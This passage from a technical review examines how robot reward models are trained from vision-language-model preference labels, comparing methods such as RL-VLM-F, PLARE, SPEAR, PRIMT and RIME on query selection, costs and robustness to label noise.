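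To learn from such labels, the reward model needs input that shows motion. Christiano and colleagues gave their video game reward model the last four screens. Chen and colleagues supplemented single-image scores with a comparing network that looks 16 steps back and gives +1 for progress, -1 for lost progress and 0 when the result is unclear. They show why looking back can matter with RingWorld, a small test task in which the agent must keep moving clockwise around a loop. Scores for single positions cannot rise all the way round, because the loop returns to its start. Agents learned the task with the comparing network but failed with a single-image reward.

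Chen and colleagues found no such benefit on the drawer task and five other control tasks, where single-image scores alone and both networks combined each reached 100% success. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, with only five test episodes per checkpoint, so they might not show moderate differences. Combining the networks did help in Minecraft, where the agent has to find and approach its target. The agent milked a cow in 95% of attempts with both networks and 50% with single-image scores alone.

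Scoring whole videos also makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compared several large reward models, including one that gives a whole episode a progress score from 1 to 5. In its tests, every step of the episode received that same score. When the task is to open a drawer, a step that pushes it shut then earns as much as the step that opens it. According to *MVR* (2026), RoboCLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text, gives a single reward at the end of the attempt. This brings back the sparse signal that a learned reward was meant to replace.

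In one intermediate design, Luu and colleagues adapted the comparison prompt to short sequences of images, listed the robot's action between each pair of frames, and asked the VLM to describe every change before choosing. More frames show more of the behaviour but make each question longer and slower to answer.

### Reasons to train a separate network

A VLM could supply the reward directly by comparing the newest image with an earlier one at every step, but the main obstacle is the time this takes. Chen and colleagues timed six small open VLMs on one graphics card, and each question took between 0.2 and 10.4 seconds. Phi-3.5 needed 0.38 seconds per question, so the questions alone would take 4.4 days over a million steps. Their trained network cut the number of questions to about a twentieth, and a typical run finished within 24 hours. Larger reward models have the same problem, and *Harnessing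 VLM in Embodied RL* queried one only at every second step to save computation.

Relabelling the replay buffer also needs a fast reward model, because it means scoring every stored image again.

A trained network may also be more consistent than the VLM that labeled its training data. If the VLM picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can satisfy all three labels, and the best fit gives the three images equal scores. When most labels for similar pairs agree, the few that disagree have less influence on the result. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing their trained network with querying the VLM directly at every step. The trained network consistently did better, which they attribute to the smoothing of noisy answers. The VLM in that test, Phi-3.5, was right on only 54% of drawer pairs. A more accurate VLM would leave less noise to smooth, but the trained network would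 still save time.

### Training the policy without a reward model

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* argues against using a reward model because errors in the reward compound as they pass to the critic and then to the policy. Its method, PLARE, trains the policy directly on the VLM's labels. A reward model also adds settings to tune, and the reinforcement learning that follows is already sensitive to its settings.

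PLARE builds on the training method in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023), which assumes that people judge a segment by how good its decisions were, not by how much reward it contains. For example, if the only reward is for reaching a goal, a segment that heads towards the goal and one that heads away have the same total reward when neither reaches it, but a person would prefer the first. The advantage captures this difference by measuring how much better or worse an action is than following the best policy from that state.

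When the learner also gets a bonus for randomness, as in soft actor-critic, the best policy has a simple link to the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues put this into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. Each segment's score becomes

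$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and the loss for a pair is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{S_{\text{picked}}}}{e^{S_{\text{picked}}} + e^{\lambda S_{\text{other}}}} .$$

Lowering this loss makes the actions in the picked segment more likely relative to those in the rejected one. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives the rejected segment less weight, which keeps the policy close to actions that appear in the data. The method uses no reward model or critic. The unknown constant is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the same amount cannot be added to all of them.

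PLARE works offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of recordings and the robot makes no new attempts during training. The simulated data contained 2,500 Meta-World episodes per task, about half of them successful. For each task, Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of segments, seeing the first, middle and last frame of each. The comparison method used the same labels to train a reward model, then trained a policy on it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent over four seeds, taken from the best stretch of training:

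| Task | PLARE | Reward model and IQL | Imitating all the data | Direct training on ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 84.9 ± 6.3 | 67.4 ± 7.1 | 61.5 ± 3.7 | 87.0 ± 5.2 |
| Sweep Into | 65.5 ± 7.1 | 65.1 ± 7.7 | 49.3 ± 2.1 | 84.0 ± 2.8 |
| Plate Slide | 58.7 ± 6.5 | 49.0 ± 4.7 | 39.1 ± 2.5 | 57.0 ± 4.5 |
| Door Open | 70.9 ± 6.7 | 65.2 ± 10.3 | 57.5 ± 3.0 | 85.0 ± 9.9 |
| Average | 70.0 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 78.3 |

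PLARE's advantage is large on the drawer, smaller on Plate Slide and Door Open, and absent on Sweep Into. Its figures use the best dropout rate for each task. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, in this case to limit the effect of wrong labels. PLARE's average was between 65% and 69% at each of the four dropout rates, above the reward model's 61.7%, so this tuning does not explain its advantage.

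The last column shows that wrong labels still affect the policy when the reward model is left out, because the policy trains on them directly. With correct labels, the same direct training gained about 18 points on Sweep Into and 14 on Door Open.

PLARE also did best on a real robot arm, where the tasks were picking up a banana and opening a drawer. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and each method got ten test attempts. The reward model produced working policies on the arm too.

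It is less clear that compounding errors caused the gap in simulation. The experiments did not run IQL on a ground-truth reward, so the gap could come from the reward model's errors, IQL's weaknesses, or both. Unlike the one Wang and colleagues designed, the reward model took state values as input instead of images and received no new labels as the policy improved. The PLARE paper suggests that the reward model needed more tuning for offline use.

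Venkataraman and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about offline tests. They ran IQL on recordings of a drawer task that varied in quality, once with a reward learned from VLM labels and once with an uninformative reward that was the same at every step. On recordings from a partly trained policy, the learned reward gave 85% success and the constant reward 84%. On random recordings, the figures were 91% and 19%. When the data already contain many good attempts, a policy can do well by staying close to them, so the quality of the reward has little effect on the success rate. This may also be true of PLARE's data, in which about half the episodes were successful.

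Hejna and colleagues compared direct training with a reward model and IQL more broadly. With simulated labels, state inputs and one comparison for every two segments, direct training outperformed the reward model on five of six Meta-World tasks. When the policy learned from images instead, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Results with a few hundred human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots were mixed. The evidence therefore favours direct training in some offline settings, but does not show that using a reward model generally hurts performance.

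PLARE takes less time to train than the version with a reward model, but the saving is small compared with the time spent on labelling. On the drawer task, PLARE trained for 0.4 hours and the reward-model version for 1.3 hours, after each had spent about 10 hours querying the VLM.

A reward model also helps when a robot learns by trial and error, because it can score movements the robot has never made before without querying the VLM again. With direct training, PLARE can learn only from labelled pairs, and Hejna and colleagues left to future work a version that keeps collecting labels during training.

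## Choosing what to compare while the robot learns

A VLM can judge only a small share of the images that a learning robot produces. In the drawer experiment by Wang and colleagues, the VLM compared 10 pairs of images for every 1,000 steps the arm took. The choice of pairs therefore matters, and so does the arm's behaviour up to that point, because a useful comparison needs two images that show different amounts of progress.

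### One pass through the loop

RL-VLM-F, a method by Wang and colleagues, begins with a random policy, a random reward model and no data. The policy controls the arm and trains on the reward model's current scores. Every 4,000 steps on the drawer task, the program draws 40 random pairs from all the images saved so far, and the VLM compares the images in each pair. The reward model trains on these new labels and all the earlier ones, then rescores every step in the replay buffer. The policy then resumes acting and training.

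PEBBLE introduced this rescoring, known as relabelling. An early reward model, trained on a few dozen labels, might score a half-open drawer at -0.2, and a later one might score it at 0.5. Without relabelling, the buffer would hold both scores for nearly identical situations, and the critic would learn something in between, even though the newer labels have made the lower score obsolete. Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 comparisons from a scripted oracle, and it significantly improved the walker's performance.

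If the buffer keeps every image, the first relabelling pass scores 4,000 images, the second 8,000, and so on. A run of a million steps needs 250 passes and about 125 million scores. Katkuri and colleagues limit the buffer to 100,000 images to stop each pass from growing without bound, but their runs were only 100,000 steps long, so the limit never removed anything.

### When the questions run out

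Each run has a query budget. Dividing it by the number of questions per session, and multiplying by the steps between sessions, gives the point at which labelling ends. For the tasks of Wang and colleagues, this works out as follows:

| Task | Questions per session | Steps between sessions | Query budget | Labelling ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 steps |
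| Pole on a cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 steps |
| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 steps |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 steps |

After that point the reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps changing. In Fold Cloth this happens very early because of the usage limit on GPT-4V. The early stop matters less than the step count suggests, because each step in this task is a complete move. The robot already holds a corner of the cloth, and its action is to choose where to put it down. Ten thousand steps are thus 10,000 placements, whereas in the drawer task they would be only 20 episodes.

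Shorter runs never use up a budget of 20,000 questions. Wu and colleagues asked 40 questions every 10,000 steps, or 4,000 over a million steps. Katkuri and colleagues asked four every 500 steps and stopped at 728. The original drawer experiment used 10 questions per 1,000 steps, compared with 4 for Wu and colleagues and 8 for Katkuri and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F as a baseline for SPEAR, they therefore asked less than half as many questions per step as in the original experiment.

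### Nothing to compare at the start

An untrained arm moves at random, and the drawer stays shut. If the arm is transparent in the images, nearly all of them look the same, and a careful VLM will abstain on almost every pair. If the arm is visible, the images differ, but mostly in ways that have little to do with opening the drawer. Because the arm makes little progress without guidance, the reward model has few examples of progress to learn from, and it needs those examples to guide the arm.

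PEBBLE's answer is to let the robot explore before the first question. During this phase the reward for a state $s_t$ is

$$r = \log \| s_t - s_t^{k} \|,$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states already in the buffer. States unlike anything stored so far pay the most, so the robot spreads out. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 steps of this, and on the four-legged walker it improved both the speed of learning and the final result. Katkuri and colleagues used 9,000 steps and then reset the critics, which had learned to estimate novelty. They acknowledge that this phase sits badly with their aim of training physical robots, because the arm seeks out unusual positions before it has received any feedback on its behaviour.

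The novelty reward also doesn't depend on the task, so an arm can earn it by moving to new parts of the workspace without touching the handle. In SPEAR, Wu and colleagues replace it with a warm-up reward that the VLM writes as code. The VLM receives the task description and a list of quantities the code can read, and returns a function that rewards coarse progress, such as approaching the object, lining up with it and touching it. The code may use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as distances between objects, and not the goal coordinates available in a simulator.

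The policy trains on this code at first, while the program collects comparisons and fits the reward model in the background. Once the warm-up return has not improved for a set number of consecutive episodes, the policy switches to the learned reward. From then on, a random policy takes over for stretches of some episodes to stop the arm from settling into a narrow routine. The probability of this is inversely proportional to the square root of the episode number, so by episode 100 it is a tenth of what it was at episode 1.

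SPEAR's policies therefore do not learn from preferences alone. When SPEAR beats RL-VLM-F, better questions can be only part of the explanation.

Wu and colleagues tested the two exploration aids separately. Asking a real VLM would have taken too long, so they built a simulated labeller. It takes the difference in simulator reward between two images and converts it into an equivalent gap between video frames. It then abstains, answers correctly or answers wrongly at the average rates they had measured for five VLMs at that gap. These are the success rates at the end of training:

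| Exploration | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither aid | 24.8% ± 16.2 |
| Coded warm-up | 67.0% ± 21.9 |
| Random stretches | 73.6% ± 19.5 |
| Both | 88.3% ± 11.7 |

The random stretches need no VLM or object positions, yet on their own they did about as well as the coded warm-up alone. Using both made the biggest difference to speed. Halfway through training, the full method had reached 92.7%, while neither aid alone had passed 40%.

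### Scoring a pair before asking about it

Drawing pairs at random wastes questions on comparisons the reward model can already predict. By default, PEBBLE uses an older remedy, which is to draw a large batch of pairs and ask about those where the predicted probability of preference is closest to 0.5. This worked better than random pairs on the four-legged walker, but Lee and colleagues saw no extra gain on two easier walking and running tasks.

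Their judge was a scripted oracle, which can rank any two segments however similar they are. A VLM often abstains or guesses when two images look alike, as they do in many pairs with a prediction near 0.5. Choosing pairs by uncertainty can therefore send the VLM the ones it is least able to judge.

SPEAR gives each candidate pair a score with two factors:

$$\text{score} = D \times I .$$

$D$ is the predicted probability that the VLM will give an answer, and $I$ is the information that an answer would be expected to provide. An abstention provides none, so the product is the expected information from asking. The second factor is

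$$I = H(\bar P) - \overline{H(P)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty and is largest, at 0.693, when $p$ is 0.5. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction of different reward models that all fit the labels so far. The second is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions.

Suppose the three networks in an ensemble give the first image a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 0.693, while the networks' individual uncertainties average 0.448. $I$ is the difference, 0.245, and a label would show which network is closer to the truth. If all three networks predict 0.5, $I$ is zero because their predictions are the same and a label would not favor one network over another.

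If the VLM has only a 30% chance of answering the first question, that question's score drops to 0.074. A less informative pair, with $I$ at 0.12 and a 90% chance of an answer, scores 0.108 and ranks higher. Finally, the method picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs, because otherwise many of the 40 questions would be nearly identical.

The formula treats every answer as correct. This matters less than it might, because a VLM tends to be right about the pairs it is likely to answer.

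Wu and colleagues predict $D$ with a small network trained on which earlier questions got an answer. Its inputs, computed with the VLM's image encoder, measure the overall difference between the two images and local differences, such as a gripper that is open in one and closed in the other. The method needs access to the VLM's internals or a substitute encoder. The program also recalibrates the predictor regularly on recent questions, since the images change as the policy learns.

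The predictor's mean squared error was 0.151 on answers from the drawer task. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25, so the predictor is useful, but its predictions are often uncertain. Using only the overall features gave 0.154, which suggests a simpler predictor would do nearly as well.

With the simulated labeller again, the four ways of choosing pairs gave these final success rates on the drawer:

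| Pairs chosen by | Success |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 14.0% ± 15.9 |
| Uncertainty alone | 21.0% ± 19.0 |
| Predicted chance of an answer alone | 69.7% ± 24.3 |
| Both | 80.7% ± 13.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding abstentions. The 11 points that information gain adds are small compared with the variation between runs. The simulated labeller may also make the predictor look better than it would with a real VLM, because the simulated abstentions depend only on the difference in reward, and vary smoothly with it. A real VLM's abstentions can also depend on the viewpoint or on what the gripper covers, which may make them harder to predict.

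Random pairs have done much better elsewhere. Katkuri and colleagues reached their 92% on the drawer with 728 randomly drawn pairs. Their VLM, schedule, camera view and exploration phase all differed from SPEAR's, so it's unclear why the results differ, but theirs show that clever selection isn't always necessary.

Selection seems to matter more when fewer questions are allowed. In a follow-up, Katkuri and colleagues allowed only one ranking of three images per round, or 182 rankings per run. Random images gave 27% success over three seeds, while images picked to show different stages of the task gave 93%. This gap probably overstates the benefit of selection, because two more seeds with random images reached 85% and 80%, raising the five-seed average for random images to 49%.

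Asking more questions is an alternative to choosing better ones. On Door Close, with varied images throughout, increasing the rankings per round from one to five raised average success from 25% to 62%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the three seeds, which rose from 0% to 100%, while another stayed at 10%.

### The cost of reaching 30% success

The drawer run that needed 1,640 questions to reach 30% success was the baseline for a test of SPEAR's selection. Wu and colleagues used a real VLM here, the open model InternVL3-78B, and ran SPEAR without its coded warm-up, so this is a cleaner test of selection than the overall success rates. The abstentions, steps and separate times below follow from the figures they report:

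| | RL-VLM-F, random pairs | SPEAR, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 911 | 284 |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Simulator steps | 410,000 | 240,000 |
| Labelling time | 13.6 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Training the predictor | none | 0.8 hours |
| Total | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

SPEAR asked 680 fewer questions and received 627 fewer abstentions, so the two methods needed almost the same number of usable labels. Selection helped mainly by collecting those labels sooner, with each session of 40 questions producing about 28 instead of 18.

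The totals cover only labelling and predictor training, not simulation or policy updates. They also depend on a slow VLM judge, which takes about 30 seconds per question. Training the predictor adds 115 seconds per session, so the time saved would shrink with a faster VLM and disappear at 4 seconds per question. A user who pays for each question would still save money.

Another way to cut the number of questions is to let a faster model answer the easy ones. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a CLIP-style model for this. The model's scores are too noisy to train a robot directly, but it labels a pair in under 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

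ROVED checks each cheap label against the reward model's prediction. It measures the disagreement as $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the cheap label. When the disagreement is small, ROVED uses the label for training unchanged. When it exceeds 6.9, meaning that $P$ is less than one in a thousand, ROVED flips the label. The pairs in between are uncertain, and ROVED sends some of them to the expensive judge. The judge's answers train the reward model and also fine-tune two small layers on top of the cheap model, which improves later labels.

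On a few Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F with 10,000 VLM questions instead of 20,000. Performance fell when Ghosh and colleagues sent the expensive judge random pairs instead of uncertain ones.

The flipping rule carries some risk, since a confident mistake by the reward model would turn a correct label into a wrong one. The rule may never have applied in the VLM experiments, because they used single images, and scores between -1 and 1 cannot produce a disagreement above 2.13.

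### Learning on a physical robot

Wu and colleagues ran SPEAR's whole loop on a real robot, the left arm of a Mobile ALOHA, with a fixed side camera and no training in simulation. Each episode had 50 steps of about a second, and each step moved the gripper at most 2 centimetres. After every 10 episodes, a small open VLM on a local computer labelled 20 comparisons.

| Task | Steps until the policy converged | Comparisons | Episodes |
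|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 | 364 |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 | 332 |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 | 252 |

The drawer task took about five and a half hours of robot time, not counting resets and labelling. Wu and colleagues report no success rates or repeated runs, so the result shows that the loop can work on hardware but not how reliably.

It also did not remove the human work, because a person put the object back by hand between episodes, which means roughly 360 resets for the drawer. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, the same person could have answered all 720 comparisons in an hour or less, so resetting the scene on a real robot can be more work than comparing the robot's attempts.

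The arm sometimes pushed too hard against an object, so Wu and colleagues also added two safeguards by hand. They restricted the arm's workspace and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever a collision or other obstacle stopped the gripper from moving as commanded.

### Two judges and invented examples

SPEAR chooses among the images the robot happens to produce. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model add examples of its own and uses two judges for each comparison.

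One judge is a language model that reads the recorded positions and actions as text. It can follow timing and order but may misjudge where things are. The other is a vision-language model (VLM) that looks at selected frames, usually 10 to 20 per attempt on Meta-World, and is better at judging positions. A program picks the frames where the motion nearly stops, changes abruptly or enters a new phase. Each judge compares the two attempts several times, with their order shuffled to guard against order bias, and the majority answer counts.

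Each majority answer gets a confidence, the average of two numbers: the judge's stated confidence and the share of its answers that agreed. If three of five answers favour the first attempt, with a mean stated confidence of 0.9, the result is $(0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75$. A set of weighted rules then combines the judges:

- If they agree and at least one is confident, their answer stands.
- If they disagree, the VLM's answer gets more weight when the frames look very different, and the language model's when one attempt moves much more jerkily than the other.
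- If neither is confident, the pair gets no label.

One of the two kinds of invented examples is made before training starts. The language model writes a plan for the task and turns it into code, which is run from different starting positions and with different settings to fill the buffer with 200 attempts. Some fail, but even an arm that reaches for a button and misses gives the judges something to compare with random movement. This addresses the starting problem more directly than novelty does, as long as the language model can write a controller that roughly works.

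During training, the language model also edits attempts that won a comparison. It makes one small change for the worse, such as a hesitation before grasping a cube, and leaves the other steps alone apart from some smoothing around the edit. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ of the original and $r'_t$ the reward for the same step of the edited copy, the extra loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{edited}} \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r'_t - r_t}\right) + \sum_{\text{unedited}} (r_t - r'_t)^2 .$$

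The first sum is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to single steps, and it raises the original's reward above the copy's where they differ. The second sum keeps their rewards equal everywhere else. An ordinary comparison of two long attempts shows only which was better overall, but this loss trains the reward model on the step that made the difference. The edited copies are not always physically realistic, since an arm that hesitated would normally reach every later step late.

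Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested PRIMT on two simulated walking and balancing tasks and six arm tasks, with five seeds each and GPT-4o for every AI judge. It did better than the other methods with AI judges on all eight tasks. It came close to a scripted oracle overall and beat it on Sweep Into and peg insertion. It fell 1.9% to 17.3% short of training directly on the simulator's dense reward.

PRIMT's margin over RL-VLM-F is hard to interpret because, in these experiments, RL-VLM-F's reward model took images as input while PRIMT's took the simulator's state values. Some of the margin may come from that easier input rather than from better labels.

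The ablations avoid this problem by comparing PRIMT with reduced versions of itself, on opening a door and picking up an object. Without the 200 starting attempts, the robot learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level. Removing the edited copies, or only the extra loss, lowered the final result considerably, and so did removing the rules that combine the two judges. Giving one model both the text and the frames worked poorly.

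On Meta-World, PRIMT's model fees averaged about \$120 and training took 6.8 hours, compared with \$84 and 4.3 hours for RL-VLM-F. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost \$1,000 to \$2,000. Switching to the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the fees by 94% and performance by 16 to 26%. Both models are now old, so the ratios are more informative than the prices.

PRIMT also tested policies trained in simulation on a physical Kinova Jaco arm. Its policies lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10. Policies from an earlier method, which uses language models alone as judges, succeeded in 4 lifting trials and 2 stacking trials. With ten trials per task, the difference in lifting could easily be chance. The policies did not learn on the arm, so these trials test the transfer from simulation, whereas SPEAR's robot had to learn from its own attempts.

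## How wrong labels change the learned reward

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini-1.5-Flash label pairs from the drawer task, and it got 36.4% of them wrong. Whether the arm will learn to open the drawer also depends on which kinds of pairs are mislabelled. A reward model can average out errors that are spread evenly across all kinds of pairs. But if most of the errors are on pairs that look alike, the learned reward can be right almost everywhere and still be wrong over the last few centimetres, where the task succeeds or fails.

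Label errors are called uniform noise if every label has the same chance of being flipped, and feature-dependent noise if that chance depends on the pair of images.

### Errors that are equally likely on every pair

Suppose one image shows an open drawer and the other a closed one, and the labeller picks the closed drawer with probability $\varepsilon$. If the network gives the open drawer a probability $P$ of winning, its average loss over many such labels is

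$$\bar\ell = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln P - \varepsilon \ln(1-P).$$

This is smallest when $P = 1-\varepsilon$. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of

$$R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{closed}} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The open drawer still scores higher, but by less than the 2.20 that a 10% error rate would give. At 40% the difference is 0.41, and at 50% it is zero, so the network learns no preference between the two. Above 50%, the open drawer scores lower.

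The image networks that Wang and colleagues used can't produce a reward difference above 2. On clear-cut pairs, matching any label error rate below about 12% would take a difference of at least 2, so the best fit stays at 2 for all of these rates.

This calculation assumes many labels. With only a few, the majority can be wrong by chance. At a 30% error rate, the majority of five labels on similar pairs is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 2.6% for 21 labels. More labels can therefore make up for uniform noise.

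A user who knows the error rate can also correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for language models trained on preferences, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a 30% error rate, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, this cancels the effect of the flipped labels. At a 50% error rate, the formula's denominator is zero, so no correction is possible. The formula also uses a single error rate for all pairs, so if hard pairs are mislabeled more often than easy ones, it overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones.

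### Errors only on near-identical images

VLM accuracy rises steeply with the visual difference between two images, so VLM errors are unlikely to be uniform. A small example shows why this matters. Take four images of the drawer: closed, half open, nearly open and fully open, where "nearly open" is just short of passing the success check. Suppose there are many labels, spread equally over the six possible pairs, and that scores must lie between -1 and 1. The best-fitting scores are then:

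| Drawer | No errors | One label in six wrong on every pair | Coin flips between nearly and fully open | Nearly open always beats fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Half open | -0.60 | -0.38 | -0.48 | -0.60 |
| Nearly open | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The uniform errors leave all four states in the right order. The last column has as many wrong labels, but they are all on one pair, and the learned reward is now highest for stopping short. An arm that maximises this reward would pull the drawer most of the way and fail every episode.

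Random labels do less damage. The closed and half-open drawers still rank below the other two, so the arm still learns to pull. But it earns no extra reward for the last few centimetres, so whether it finishes depends on chance. A real network might still extrapolate from the other images and score the open drawer highest, but these labels don't ensure it.

Abstaining on the hard pair gives the same scores as flipping a coin, because neither indicates which state is better. But with few labels, abstaining is safer, since a few guesses can favour the wrong state by chance. Asking only about distinguishable pairs, as Wu and colleagues do, also avoids bad labels, but it can't recover the missing distinction near the goal, which requires a clearer image, a better-defined goal or a more accurate judge.

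*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for certain kinds of feature-dependent noise, a method that learns to classify the noisy data well also classifies the clean data well. This is plausible if the labels for every kind of pair are right even slightly more than half the time. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that without clean samples or strong assumptions, a learner can't eliminate an error proportional to the average noise rate. If a VLM consistently gets one kind of pair wrong, a learner can't tell those labels from consistently correct ones.

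### Filtering out suspicious labels

Research on wrong labels in robot learning first focused on human judges. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built scripted judges with different faults. One flipped 10% of its labels at random, and another made more mistakes when the two segments had closer rewards. PEBBLE often did badly with either judge.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to PEBBLE. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a label with a large loss is suspicious. If the loss on correctly labelled pairs is at most $\rho$, the network gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A flipped label then has a loss of at least

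$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 2.35, well above the loss on any correct label. RIME sets its threshold near this bound, with an extra tolerance that shrinks during training. It trains on labels below the threshold, flips those with very high losses using the rule that ROVED later used, and leaves out the rest. It also pretrains the reward model on the novelty reward from the exploration phase, because a filter based on a random network would make many mistakes early on.

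When 30% of a scripted oracle's labels were flipped at random, RIME reached 80% success on Button Press over ten runs, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. On Hammer, where the arm drives in a nail, RIME reached 58.5% and PEBBLE 8.6%, but RIME's results had a standard deviation of 42 points. RIME's success on Button Press fell to 39% with 10,000 labels instead of 20,000.

The filter can't separate right labels from wrong ones when two images are nearly identical, because a well-trained network gives each image a probability near 0.5 and either label then has a loss of about 0.69. The filter can also fail when the VLM is consistently wrong about some kind of pair. The network may learn the mistake, and the filter will then flag the occasional correct label as suspicious.

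Two studies suggest that this matters for real VLM labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried mean absolute error, a loss that limits the influence of any single label. With uniform errors, it raised PEBBLE's success on Button Press from 22% to 71%. Luu and colleagues made the same change to RL-VLM-F and saw only a slight improvement. They suspect that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem than wrong labels. The studies also used different tasks and inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

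### Tests with structured errors

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the behaviour being compared. They used three simulated locomotion tasks (a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged walker) and three Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. A scripted oracle supplied the labels, and a program then corrupted 10 to 40% of them in one of several ways:

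- **Magnitude noise** depends on how much the segments differ in one physical quantity, such as the torque at the joints.
- **Similarity noise** makes errors more likely when the segments are close together. One version measures distance on the recorded states and actions, and another on a compressed summary of them.
- **Margin noise** flips the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest according to the current reward model.
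- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with magnitude or similarity.

These are RIME's average ground-truth returns at a 30% error rate. The scales differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Task | Uniform | Magnitude | Similarity | Margin | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 625 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 440 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
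| Four-legged walker | 313 | 216 | 214 | 195 | 156 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 3,477 | 1,306 | 865 | 1,124 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 1,477 | 851 | 860 | 821 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 3,897 | 197 | 1,618 | 385 |

Errors on similar or closely scored pairs usually did more damage than uniform errors, though the walker was the clear exception. Magnitude noise was often easier to handle. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to detect it because the wrong labels all share an obvious feature.

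Across all error rates and noise types, structured noise gave a lower average return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons on the locomotion tasks and 49 of 60 on Meta-World. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Sweep Into, for example, the uniform result at a 30% error rate has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Li and colleagues chose the mix in the magnitude hybrid separately for each locomotion task and error rate, which may make the hybrid look worse than it would with a fixed mix.

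Another version of the noise is adversarial and flips the labels that RIME's filter is least likely to catch. On the walker, RIME did better with this noise than with uniform noise. This may be because a wrong label with a small loss also changes the network less, so the wrong labels that escape the filter tend to be less harmful.

Li and colleagues also report that methods without a filter can beat RIME. They compared it with PEBBLE and two of its variants, SURF and RUNE, and RIME came first in 6% of cases on the cheetah, 37% on the walker and 44% on the four-legged walker. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25% of cases, so RIME won more often than that on the two walkers and less often on the cheetah. SURF often did worst, probably because it uses its reward model to label extra pairs and so multiplies its own mistakes. The evidence shows that RIME's filter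 is unreliable when errors are structured, but not that leaving it out is generally better.

Some filters have also worked on errors made by people rather than generated at random. Cheng and colleagues had five students with no robotics background judge a one-legged robot's attempts at backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert-written reward, yet RIME taught the robot to do repeated backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

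TREND trains three reward models, each of which selects the 60% of labels with the smallest loss for another to train on. It also gives the policy one to three expert demonstrations to imitate. With VLM labels, TREND reached about 90% success on the drawer, compared with about 20% for RL-VLM-F and 40% for RL-VLM-F with a demonstration, so the demonstrations explain only part of the gain. On Hammer and Button Press, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, TREND performed poorly too.

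### Error rates of Qwen2.5-VL

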